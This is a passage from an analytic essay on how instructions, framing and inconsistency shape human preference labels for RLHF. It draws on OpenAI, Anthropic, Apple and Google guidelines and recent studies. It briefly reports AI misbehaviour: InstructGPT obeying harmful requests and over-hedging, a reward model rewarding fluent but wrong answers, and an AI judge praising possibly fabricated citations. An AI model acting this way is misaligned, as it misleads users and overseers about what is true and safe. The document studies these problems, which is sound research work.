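| Default order | Truth and harmlessness outrank helpfulness | Whether the task is one of the "most tasks" the order covers |
| Exception | A big gain in help can outweigh a small loss elsewhere, if the stakes are low | How much is "much", how little is "slightly", and which unlisted domains are high-stakes |
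| Tie rule | Likely harm to the end user decides between different faults | How likely the harm is and whom the task affects most |
| Customer-assistant test | Whose position to imagine | What they would want in that position |
| Best judgement | Nothing | Whatever the other clauses leave open |

The exception also has an odd logical property. Suppose an annotator takes "much more helpful" to mean at least three points higher out of ten, and "slightly less harmless" to mean at most one point lower. Three equally truthful outputs answer a low-stakes question.

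| Output | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 8 |
| Moderate | 5 | 7 |
| Frank | 8 | 6 |

The rule ranks the three outputs in a circle. The moderate output beats the cautious one because it gains three points of helpfulness and loses only one of harmlessness. The frank output beats the moderate one for the same reason. But the frank output loses to the cautious one, because a two-point gap in harmlessness is no longer slight and the default order applies.

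No trade-off weight or reward model can reproduce these three verdicts, because scores that put moderate above cautious and frank above moderate must also put frank above cautious. An annotator who ranks all three responses at once has to break the rule for at least one pair. The cycle depends on the cutoffs, but other cutoffs also produce it whenever two slight losses add up to one that isn't slight.

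### The opposite order in training

OpenAI told the annotators who labelled InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness above both truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed the order for the final evaluations because, as Ouyang and colleagues put it, truth and harmlessness are "what we really care about".

They had a practical reason for the difference. A model that puts harmlessness first has to refuse some requests, and OpenAI would have had to decide which. Whether a text is harmful can depend on the product it's used in. For example, a customer building a filter for toxic language may need toxic examples to train it. The researchers thought customers should probably be able to adjust what a model refuses, and worried that a model trained to refuse would also turn down innocent requests. They left these decisions to later work.

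The sleeping-pill pair shows how the reversal affects a label. Response A, which gives general guidance on coming off the pill, scores 8 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness. Response B, which mostly urges the user to see a doctor, scores 4 for helpfulness and 8 for harmlessness. The training order puts helpfulness first, so A wins by 8 to 4 and the annotator doesn't need to consider the harmlessness scores.

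The evaluation order puts B ahead, so A can win only through the exception. A is twice as helpful, which should count as "much". It is debatable whether losing three points of harmlessness is slight, but B wins either way because medical advice is on the list of high-stakes domains.

So an annotator who follows the instructions gives the pair opposite labels in the two phases, even if their views on medicines and risk stay the same. Putting helpfulness first is equivalent to a trade-off weight close to zero, and the evaluation rules for a medical question are equivalent to a very large one. An annotator whose own weight is 2 would choose B without the instructions but has to record A in the training data, so that label is evidence of OpenAI's priorities and the annotator's obedience.

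If the question were about getting paint off a window frame and the scores were the same, the evaluation rules would no longer settle which response is better. The stakes would be low, so the result would depend on whether a three-point gap counts as "slightly less harmless", and two conscientious annotators could disagree about that. The scores for the pill question are also open to argument. An annotator who expects the user to stop taking the pill whatever the chatbot says might consider B more dangerous because it offers so little guidance. If B were scored that way, both orders would favour A.

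Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that they usually follow a user's instruction even when doing so could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. This fits the order of priorities used in training, but a model trained to follow instructions might do this whatever the order, so the behaviour can't be attributed to the order alone.

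OpenAI's priorities also varied with the task. In a test of toxic language, annotators ranked continuations of a sentence that might itself be offensive. If all the continuations were plausible, they had to favour the less toxic one even when another was a little more natural. Earlier in the project, annotators had marked whether each output was "potentially harmful". That question required too much speculation about how people would use the text, so OpenAI replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether an output denigrated a protected class. However, OpenAI kept the word "harmless" in the evaluation rules for ranking outputs, so annotators still had to do much of the same speculation.

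People can find instructions clear and still apply them differently. All 19 annotators who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, but the training annotators disagreed with one another on more than a quarter of comparisons.

### Asking for honesty

Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much, which may have been an unintended effect of one instruction. When the model was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, its answer began with a disclaimer that the result couldn't be predicted accurately, followed by a list of some of the factors involved. Only after that did the answer include the possibility that the pumpkin would be obliterated.

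The researchers suspected that this came partly from the labelling instructions, which told annotators to reward epistemic humility, or willingness to admit the limits of one's knowledge. Annotators may therefore have tended to choose outputs that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to score hedging highly. OpenAI didn't test this explanation, but it is plausible, because annotators need some knowledge of the subject to judge whether doubt is justified but not to notice hedging. The label records only which output won, so the reward model gets no information about whether the annotator was responding to justified doubt or just to hedging.

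Anthropic gave its crowdworkers far less guidance in 2022. Bai and colleagues write that they did not aim to "define or prescribe" what helpful and harmless mean. They think human feedback is most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to formalise. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

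They did tell crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and to reward only replies that were both helpful and honest. The researchers credit this with making their models somewhat more honest. But they didn't expect crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

The reward model had a related weakness. In one example from a test, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests a Google search. In the other, it gives a fluent explanation with mistakes. Anthropic's researchers considered the admission better, but the reward model strongly preferred the explanation. All three of its confident errors in the test were of this type. The example may exaggerate the problem, because researchers wrote the misleading reply themselves and the reward model was trained only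 on text written by language models.

OpenAI ended up with a model that expressed too much doubt, and Anthropic with a reward model that sometimes scored admissions of ignorance too low. Other differences between the projects could explain these different results, but in both cases designers asked for a virtue that annotators often couldn't verify from the text.

Anthropic had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness in separate tasks, so it didn't have to rank one against the other in the instructions. The designers weighed the two later, when they combined the datasets.

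Both companies also discarded close comparisons. OpenAI dropped ties before training its reward model, and Anthropic excluded comparisons where the crowdworker expressed only the weakest available preference. A tie option may not identify many hard cases, though. In *HREF* (2024), which evaluates how well models follow instructions, annotators who could declare a tie did so only 4.9% of the time.

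### Descriptive and prescriptive instructions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) provides terms for the difference between the two companies' approaches. Descriptive instructions invite annotators to give their own views, so the dataset works like a detailed survey of what people believe. Prescriptive instructions set out one view for annotators to apply, so that a model trained on their labels will apply it consistently.

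Researchers who want to know what people consider hateful need descriptive instructions, while a social media company that wants software to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones. In the terms of the previous section, descriptive instructions suit annotators who represent a community or supply evidence of its views, and prescriptive instructions suit annotators who extend the designers' judgement.

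Whether the instructions are prescriptive or descriptive changes what a disagreement between annotators means. Under prescriptive instructions, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need work, and designers can find out which. They can also publish the guidelines so that outsiders can object to them. Under descriptive instructions, a disagreement may be a real difference in belief, which the designers wanted to find, or a mistake, and they can't tell which from the labels.

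Röttger and colleagues don't consider either approach superior, but they object to datasets whose designers never choose between them. The labels in such datasets don't reflect one belief consistently or record a range of beliefs in a form anyone can interpret. Prescriptive guidelines can't anticipate every case, and even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation.

OpenAI's evaluation rules are partly prescriptive and partly descriptive. The order of priorities and the list of high-stakes domains are prescriptive, but annotators who ask themselves which output they would rather receive are reporting their own preferences. Anthropic's instructions were descriptive apart from the rule about lying, but its training procedure treated each choice as a binary label of equal weight, which hid how annotators' opinions varied.

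Instructions often mix set criteria with the annotator's own preference. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), which studies another way of collecting preferences, gave annotators points to consider, such as whether a response used natural language, and then told them to decide "based on your judgment and based on your own preference".

In a mixed scheme it matters which clause produced a given label, but designers usually can't find out. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators generally keep no record of the guidelines they relied on, and proposes that they report them along with the label. Two annotators who both chose response B for the sleeping-pill question could then give different reasons, one citing the high-stakes clause and the other citing best judgement. Only the first annotator's label would follow directly from a written rule.

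### Instructions since 2024

More recent documents rank priorities differently. The strictest is the Standardization Administration of China's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2024), a draft of a national standard that China issued in final form in April 2025. The draft requires separate rules for labels that teach a model to do tasks and labels that make it safer. In a safety comparison, the preferred response must not contain any risky content, with no exception for a response that is much more helpful, so a response must be safe before its other qualities count. When annotators disagree, an arbitrator decides, and if more than 5% of the safety labels break the rules, the whole batch is invalid.

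An appendix to the standard defines the risks, starting with violations of "socialist core values", which include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the image of the state. Later entries include discrimination, breaches of intellectual property and danger to people's health. An annotator who applies the standard faithfully will therefore mark down some political criticism as unsafe, regardless of their own opinion of it.

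The sleeping-pill pair would be hard to label under this draft, which sets extra requirements for medical information services. For these services, unreliable content that "cannot help the user" is a risk even if it contains no gross errors. Response A might fail because it endangers the user's health, and response B might fail because it offers so little guidance. If both failed, neither could be the preferred response, and someone would have to write a third.

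OpenAI now publishes the *Model Spec*, a document addressed to the model itself. The April 2025 edition acknowledges that broad goals such as helping users and preventing harm can't dictate what to do when they conflict. It therefore sets up a "chain of command", under which the model should obey users and developers unless a request falls into a specific category that calls for refusal or extra caution. This nearly reverses the 2022 evaluation rules, which put harmlessness first and made an exception for very helpful outputs. The October edition keeps the chain of command and includes "red-line principles", which describe human safety and human rights as paramount. Both editions describe what OpenAI wants from its models, but they are not instructions for annotators.

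Most evidence about the instructions given to current annotators comes from leaks and press reports. Search Engine Land's *Apple's Preference Ranking Guidelines* describes a confidential 170-page Apple document dated 27 January 2025. Reviewers use it to judge a digital assistant's replies by truthfulness, harmfulness, conciseness and overall satisfaction. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) reports that Apple released earlier versions in September and November 2024, with no huge changes between the three.

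Politico later reported more political changes in guidelines it had seen from an Apple subcontractor in Barcelona. According to MobileSyrup (2025), Politico compared a 2024 version with one introduced soon after Donald Trump returned to office. AppleInsider reports that the newer version replaced a section defining intolerance and a mention of systemic racism with a note on how discrimination is harmful. The newer version also classed diversity, equity and inclusion as a "controversial" topic and added vaccines to the list of sensitive subjects. Apple denied the report, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, and AppleInsider argues that the guidelines changed but the policy did not.

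A change like Apple's, whatever its purpose, can alter labels even if the order of priorities stays the same. Once a subject counts as controversial, an annotator has a reason to prefer the more guarded of two replies. If designers combine labels from before and after the change, the reward model learns from two sets of rules. The same could happen at other companies. OpenAI, for example, changed its instructions during the InstructGPT project as its researchers found confusing or inconsistent clauses.

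Google's contractors seem to work under prescriptive instructions. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes a Guardian report in which a woman who has worked on Google's Gemini model through the contractor GlobalLogic described her task. She saw a prompt and two responses, chose the response that fitted the guidelines better, and rated it for any violations. Futurism reports that Surge AI, a labelling company whose contractors help train models such as Anthropic's Claude, had guidelines in July 2024 on individual subjects, including medical advice, hate speech and violence.

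The time annotators have to check answers also limits what a ranking can achieve. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* covers a 2023 Bloomberg report on the guidelines for Bard, Gemini's predecessor. Google expected workers to grade some answers using what they already knew or a quick web search, and told them they didn't need to do "a rigorous fact check". One training example asked them to judge Bard's advice on doses of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Even if designers rank truth first, a confident answer with the wrong dose can win if the annotator doesn't check the dose.

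### What happens when only the instructions change

The clearest measurement of the effect of instructions comes from Röttger and colleagues, who randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and gave them all the same 200 Twitter posts. They asked the descriptive group whether they personally felt each post was hateful. They asked the prescriptive group whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and provided detailed guidelines. The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group with only a short definition.

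| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for agreement by chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. A kappa of 0.20 with 73.9% agreement implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, because one of the two labels was much more common than the other. OpenAI's annotators agreed at a similar rate, 73%, but their agreement is more impressive because the chance level there was only 50%.

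The most useful comparison is between the prescriptive and control groups, which differed only in whether they received the detailed guidelines. Those guidelines raised agreement by 21 percentage points. The short definition had no visible effect, and the people who received it disagreed about much the same posts as those asked for their own view. This suggests that annotators given a one-sentence definition of "harmless" would still rely mostly on their own ideas of harm.

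The experiment is a limited guide to comparison labels because annotators judged one post at a time by a single criterion and never had to weigh criteria against each other. High agreement also shows only that people applied the guidelines in the same way, and bad guidelines can produce it as easily as good ones.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied choices between pairs, though in a simple computer game. Participants learned how a vehicle gains and loses points as it crosses a grid, then compared short stretches of its route. One group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", another chose the path with "better immediate outcomes", and a third chose the path that reflected "better decision-making". The last two criteria can favour different paths, because a bad decision can still have a good outcome. A lottery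 ticket may win, for example, even if buying it was a bad decision.

Everyone had learned the same scoring rules, so any difference between the groups should have come from the question. Asking about immediate outcomes moved choices slightly in the intended direction, and the effect was statistically significant. Asking about decision-making had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Each group had only nine people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

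In a follow-up that added luck to the game, the researchers asked one group which path they would "prefer to start with". They wanted participants to consider both the points gained along the way and where the vehicle ended up, but the only significant shift was towards judging the quality of the decisions.

Training worked better than rewording the question. When the researchers taught people a rule and had them practise it with feedback, their choices moved clearly towards the rule, whether it concerned outcomes or decisions. But when people learned a rule in one game and applied it in another, only the simpler rule, about outcomes, still significantly affected their choices. The researchers suspect that the harder rule, about decisions, had tired people out. Designers who give annotators a long list of conditions and exceptions may run into the same problem.

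The results may not apply directly to chatbots. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most language model training concerns single replies, where judging outcomes and judging decisions are largely the same. Putting helpfulness first still differs from putting harmlessness first in single replies, but neither experiment tested that difference. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that more study was needed on exactly how different instructions affect labels and the resulting model. A direct test would give two similar groups of labelers the same conflict pairs, with instructions that differ only in the order of priorities, and count how many labels differ.

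## What one annotator's choice measures

Counting the labels that change when the instructions change is informative only if annotators would give the same labels if the instructions stayed the same. Designers usually assume they would. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this assumption and the more basic one that annotators have a preference at all when they click on a response.

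Some doubts about what an annotator's choice measures come from older research on surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers often bore little relation to their earlier ones. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference only when asked for one, and that how they are asked affects the result. People make different choices about a treatment when its 90% survival rate is described as a 10% mortality rate. They also sometimes choose option A over option B but score B higher when rating each separately.

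### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four kinds, which they illustrate with cases from PRISM, where people scored model responses from 1 to 100. In each case, one person scored the same response to the same prompt more than once.

| Kind of response | What the person scored | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| No real attitude | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
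| Preference built on the spot | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Artefact of the measurement | A reply that merely repeated the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine preference | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

The scores for the greeting reflect a non-attitude. The person apparently had no view to report, so the scores carry no information about their values. The score for the answer about Kanye West reflects a constructed preference. That answer gave the person something to judge, but it could seem balanced or evasive, and the score may have depended on which thought came to mind. The score of 47 for a reply that only repeats the question suggests that the person didn't read it carefully.

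Genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time and across wordings, fit the person's other views, and predict what they do. The insurrection case is a weak example of one, because the researchers looked only at people who had changed their scores. They classed it as genuine but unsettled because both scores were moderate and people hold real views on the subject.

All four kinds could produce the label "A over B" for the sleeping-pill pair, in which response A is more helpful and response B is safer. One annotator always picks A because their trade-off weight stays at 1, below the threshold of 1.33. A second has no fixed weight. She gives harmlessness a weight of 1.2 and picks A when she is thinking of how hard it is to get a doctor's appointment, but a week later, after hearing about a friend's bad withdrawal, she gives it 1.5 and picks B. A third has never considered the trade-off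 and clicks A to get to the next pair. A fourth is in a hurry and picks A after misreading it as the cautious response.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where someone's scores for an identical response were at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as genuine. These counts don't show how common each kind is among labels in general, because the researchers looked only for contradictions. The classification also depends on their opinion about whether anyone could have a preference about, say, a greeting. PRISM participants scored several models' opening responses side by side, so some scores may have differed simply because the same greeting looked better next to a worse one.

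### Consistent answers to different questions

Suppose a user writes that her father has just been diagnosed with Parkinson's disease and asks what happens now. Response A explains the usual course of the disease and the main treatments. Response B acknowledges the shock and talks about how families cope. An annotator will pick A if they take "helpful" to mean informative, or B if they take it to mean comforting.

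If designers show the two annotators the same pair again a month later, both repeat their choice, so a consistency check finds no problem. Each reliably reports a real preference, but they are answering different questions. Psychologists call this a failure of measurement invariance, meaning that the same item measures different things in different people.

If the two annotators understand "helpful" in the same way but disagree because they value different things, designers have a reason to keep both answers. If they would agree once someone explained the word, designers should rewrite the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria, or testing statistically whether particular items work differently in different groups.

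### How often people contradict their own ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how common inconsistency is by using software to identify items with very similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In their appendix, they checked a much wider pool of pairs and found a rate of about 54%, so the true rate in PRISM is uncertain.

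The other dataset was PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Of 673 pairs of ratings, 240 (36%) were inconsistent. That figure probably overstates the problem, because the researchers judged that the prompts in four of the seven pairs it covers differed in ways that should affect the rating. For instance, one prompt asked how a school records grades and its partner asked what personal details the school keeps on pupils, so a 15-point gap between their ratings may reflect good judgement.

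Each of the other three pairs contained the same request in different words. On these, 29% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

These swings sometimes cancel out across people. In a pair about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of annotators moved by more than 30 points, but the average ratings of the two versions were 48.2 and 49.3. In the reactor pair, however, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Adding annotators would not have closed that gap, because the wording shifted people's ratings in the same direction.

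### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked what would happen if designers dropped the least consistent annotators. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings varied about as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts.

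The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Dropping one half would move the overall average by roughly half that gap, although the paper's abstract presents all 13 points as an effect of filtering. Filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

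The ratio also probably doesn't measure only unreliability. An annotator who rates everything about self-harm near 100 gets a low ratio, while one who sensibly distinguishes a request for safety advice from a request for methods gets a higher one. Filtering by this ratio could therefore remove people for making fine distinctions. As with OpenAI's hiring test, a check meant to improve quality might select for values. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

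Both datasets consist of ratings, so any conclusion about pairwise choices is an inference. Comparisons avoid one source of inconsistency. Someone in a bad mood may score A at 60 instead of 80, but will probably score B lower too, so the order stays the same. When two responses are close, however, a small change in what the annotator notices can reverse the label.

### Asking again after three days

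More direct evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbot answers that draw on personal information about them. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A model wrote one answer in each pair with access to facts about the participant and the other without.

Ten participants returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". With so few people and pairs, this difference could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 changed answers may have been ties.

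Suppose, for simplicity, that people always pick a side, and that on each occasion they pick their usual favourite with probability p. The chance that two choices match is then

p² + (1 − p)²,

which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. On this reading, a single click shows the person's usual preference four times in five. But designers would see the same 68% if people had completely settled preferences on 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin on the other 64%, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68.

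Whether an annotator has a weak preference or is choosing at random matters for training. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that designers can defend training on it. The Bradley–Terry model already treats choices as probabilities of this kind. Random choices add only noise. Two answers per pair cannot distinguish a weak preference from random choice, but more repeats could.

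People may also be less attached to their choices than their explanations suggest. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared chatbot responses and then explained each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants did not notice 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an account of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the "specific and accurate information" in the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

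This experiment weakens the case for using written reasons as proof that a preference was settled, because people can give plausible reasons for a choice they didn't make. It doesn't show that people would have chosen differently a second time, since the explanation page showed them one response with nothing to compare it to, and some gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

### Rating, comparing and discussing

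The same annotator can label the same responses differently when the task format changes. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) took 720 pairs from Anthropic's 2022 dataset and recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course. The annotators rated single responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses in pairs. The instructions asked about "quality" and deliberately left the word undefined.

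An annotator's ratings implied the same verdict as their direct comparison in 60% of cases, barely more often than two annotators who directly compared the same pair agreed with each other (59%). Most of the mismatches between ratings and comparisons involved a tie in one and a preference in the other. If a tie counts as compatible with either choice, annotators matched themselves 88% of the time. In the other 12%, their ratings favoured one response and their direct comparison favoured the other.

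Dsouza and Kovatchev also identified the pairs on which annotators disagreed most sharply in each format. The two sets overlapped little, scoring 0.25 on a scale where 1 would mean identical sets. A pair that divides annotators in one format may not divide them in the other, so designers can't simply label it "ambiguous" and set it aside. Language models' labels also differed from people's. They correlated moderately on which response was better, but agreed poorly on how much better it was.

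Discussion can change choices too. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), three annotators with doctoral training independently ranked long research reports written by AI systems. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussing the cases on which they differed. They worked from written criteria, so some of the increase probably came from annotators pointing out things the others had missed, though some may have come from annotators deferring to one another. We can't tell from the agreement rate how much each contributed, but neither amounts to reporting a preference the annotator had from the start.

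Liu, Zhong and colleagues discarded a case when discussion produced no consensus, because the reports might each have advantages and no clear winner. This suits a benchmark that needs right answers, but it removes the conflict pairs on which informed people still weigh the criteria differently after hearing one another's reasons.

### Length, formatting and tone

An annotator's choice also depends on how the responses look. Compar:IA, a website run by the French government, shows users two anonymous chatbot responses to their own prompts and asks which they prefer. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 of these votes. They used a Bradley–Terry model with a score for each chatbot and extra terms for differences in presentation:

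P(A wins) = σ(score of A's model − score of B's model + presentation terms).

Each presentation term is the difference between A and B on some feature, multiplied by a weight estimated from the votes. The table shows the estimates from a model that includes all the features. The last column converts the odds into the chance of winning against an otherwise equal response.

| A lead of one standard deviation in | Change in the odds of winning | Chance of winning |
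|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headings | +6.8% | 51.6% |

Bold text had a larger effect (19.0%) when the model included only formatting features, because responses with a lot of bold text also tend to be long. Whether a response appeared first or second made no detectable difference.

Each of these effects barely changes a single vote, but each pushes consistently in one direction, so they don't cancel out over many votes. Adjusting for presentation moved 36 of the 116 chatbots by at least ten places in the ranking. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports larger effects in a much smaller sample of 291 clear preferences. There, a one-standard-deviation lead in headings multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.9, and a similar lead in length multiplied them by about 1.8.

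None of this proves that annotators chose badly, since a longer answer may be more complete and headings can make it easier to use. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes an open dataset of comparisons, suggests that annotators without expertise in a subject may prefer longer answers because they need the background explained. An expert might find the same answers padded. When Zilinskas and colleagues compared their adjusted and raw rankings with independent tests of ability, they found no evidence that the adjusted one fitted better.

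*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports more worrying results from clinical cases. The preferred answers were systematically longer, and preference was negatively associated with the qualities that matter most for safety. A designer who treated those choices as judgements of safety would be misled, even if the annotators chose consistently.

Zilinskas and colleagues did not measure confident tone, which is harder to count than bold text. The best evidence is individual cases, such as an Anthropic reward model that scored a fluent explanation with mistakes above an admission of ignorance. Liu, Zhong and colleagues describe an AI judge that praised a report's "specificity", citing its exact figure for power savings, while acknowledging that the report's citations might not be real. These cases show that a confident manner can win a comparison, but not how often it does or how much it affects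 human annotators.

### What annotators believe about the model

Annotators may also choose the response they think the model should learn from, even when another response is better. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if the car sometimes swerves, an annotator who rewards that road is training the car to take a route where it could fall off.

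One experiment tested whether people think this way. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, and another watched it drift across lanes and crash. Both groups then compared the same pairs of clips, in which both cars drove legally but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. People who had seen the car crash favoured caution more (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video. The analysis also used only answers given with extreme confidence, from 46 people per group.

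The study concerned driving, so applying it to chatbots is conjecture, though plausible. Suppose two annotators both give harmlessness a weight of 1. One believes the chatbot will reliably give sound advice about sleeping pills and picks response A. The other has seen it invent doses and picks B because she doesn't want to encourage it to give such advice. They have the same values, but their labels differ because they disagree about the chatbot's abilities. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators representative samples of the model's current behavior, and warn that someone could steer their labels with a misleading selection.

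### When one response is clearly better

Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable preferences where one response is plainly better, and they note that comparing two concrete responses can be easier than answering an abstract question about values. Other studies support them. For example, in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed only 56.0% of the time about which of two arguments was more persuasive, but their judgements were more consistent when an AI judge had scored the arguments far apart.

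Annotators also seem to be more consistent when the question is narrower. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some of the pairs again later with the order reversed. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Repeating an exact rating is a stricter test than picking the same side twice, though similarity involves less of a value judgement than preference.

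Combining annotators' choices can produce an accurate ranking even when individual choices are often wrong. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues had a language model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers who compared two of these documents picked the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time. When the researchers instead inferred the choice from the lawyers' scores on a list of criteria, the figure was 54.2%. Combining the comparisons for each task produced rankings that correlated at 0.908 with the intended order. Length and quality were closely linked in these documents, so length may account for part of the lawyers' success.

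The lawyers' errors could cancel out because their items had an intended order. A conflict pair like the sleeping-pill one may have no such order, and the wording or length of the responses may shift people's choices in the same direction. Designers can at least check which pairs produce stable choices. Ghafouri and colleagues propose showing annotators 5% to 8% of their items a second time, after at least 20 others. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% of a 10,000-label project would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

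## What a reward model learns when annotators weigh things differently

When an annotator's choices are stable and everyone accepts the same scores, as in the sleeping-pill example, designers can infer the annotator's trade-off weight from the choices. But most datasets pool many people's labels, which makes the labels much harder to interpret.

### What a choice shows about k

If one response is better by both criteria, the label gives no information about k, because everyone who gives harmlessness any positive weight picks that response. Only conflict pairs are informative about k. Each has a threshold value of k, equal to the difference in helpfulness divided by the difference in harmlessness. For the sleeping-pill pair, the threshold is 4/3 (about 1.33). Annotators who choose the more helpful response have a k below the threshold, and those who choose the safer one have a k above it.

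Suppose an annotator chose A, the more helpful response, and then sees a pair in which the safer response is 2 points less helpful and 3 points more harmless. She picks the safer response, so 3k > 2, which means her k is above 0.67. Her two choices put k between 0.67 and 1.33. A third pair with a threshold of 1 would halve that range, but a thousand more pairs with a threshold of 1.33 would not narrow it.

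Annotators who misread or waver don't give firm bounds like these, but designers can still estimate k from many labels. Liu and colleagues point out in their statistical survey that when a score is a weighted sum of features, fitting the Bradley–Terry model amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. With helpfulness and harmlessness as the features, the regression estimates a weight for each, and k is the second weight divided by the first. This requires scores for each criterion, which ordinary comparison labels don't include, and labels from one person or from people who share the same k.

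### Two kinds of annotator

Suppose instead that 60% of annotators have a k of 1 and 40% have a k of 2. The reward model's training data includes their labels for the sleeping-pill pair but not who gave them.

| | Total for the 60% (k = 1) | Total for the 40% (k = 2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 13 | 18 | 15.0 |
| Response B | 12 | 20 | 15.2 |

Response A receives 60% of the labels. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches that share, so the fitted model scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But B is worth 0.2 points more on average, because the minority lose 2 points if they get A, while the majority lose 1 point if they get B.

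Taking the average assumes that a point means the same to everyone. The table gives each total in points of helpfulness, but we could also use points of harmlessness, by dividing each total by the person's k. The minority's totals then become 9 for A and 10 for B, and the averages become 11.4 and 11.2, so A leads by 0.2 even though no annotator has changed their mind. Each label compares two responses for one person, so no number of labels can show which unit is right. Anyone who objects that the reward model departs from the average therefore has to defend a choice of unit as well.

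The gap of 0.41 is also ambiguous, because it would be the same if all the annotators had the same value of k and each picked A 60% of the time because they were unsure. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores.

Tuning can then enlarge a modest gap between the shares of annotators who prefer each response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for a language model that tuning has fully optimised. The probability of each response is proportional to its starting probability times e^(s × score), where s increases as the penalty for moving away from the starting model gets weaker. If A and B start out equally likely and s is 1, the tuned model gives A 60% of the time, matching the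 annotators. If s is 10, it gives A about 58 times as often as B, the answer the minority preferred.

### Adding a refusal

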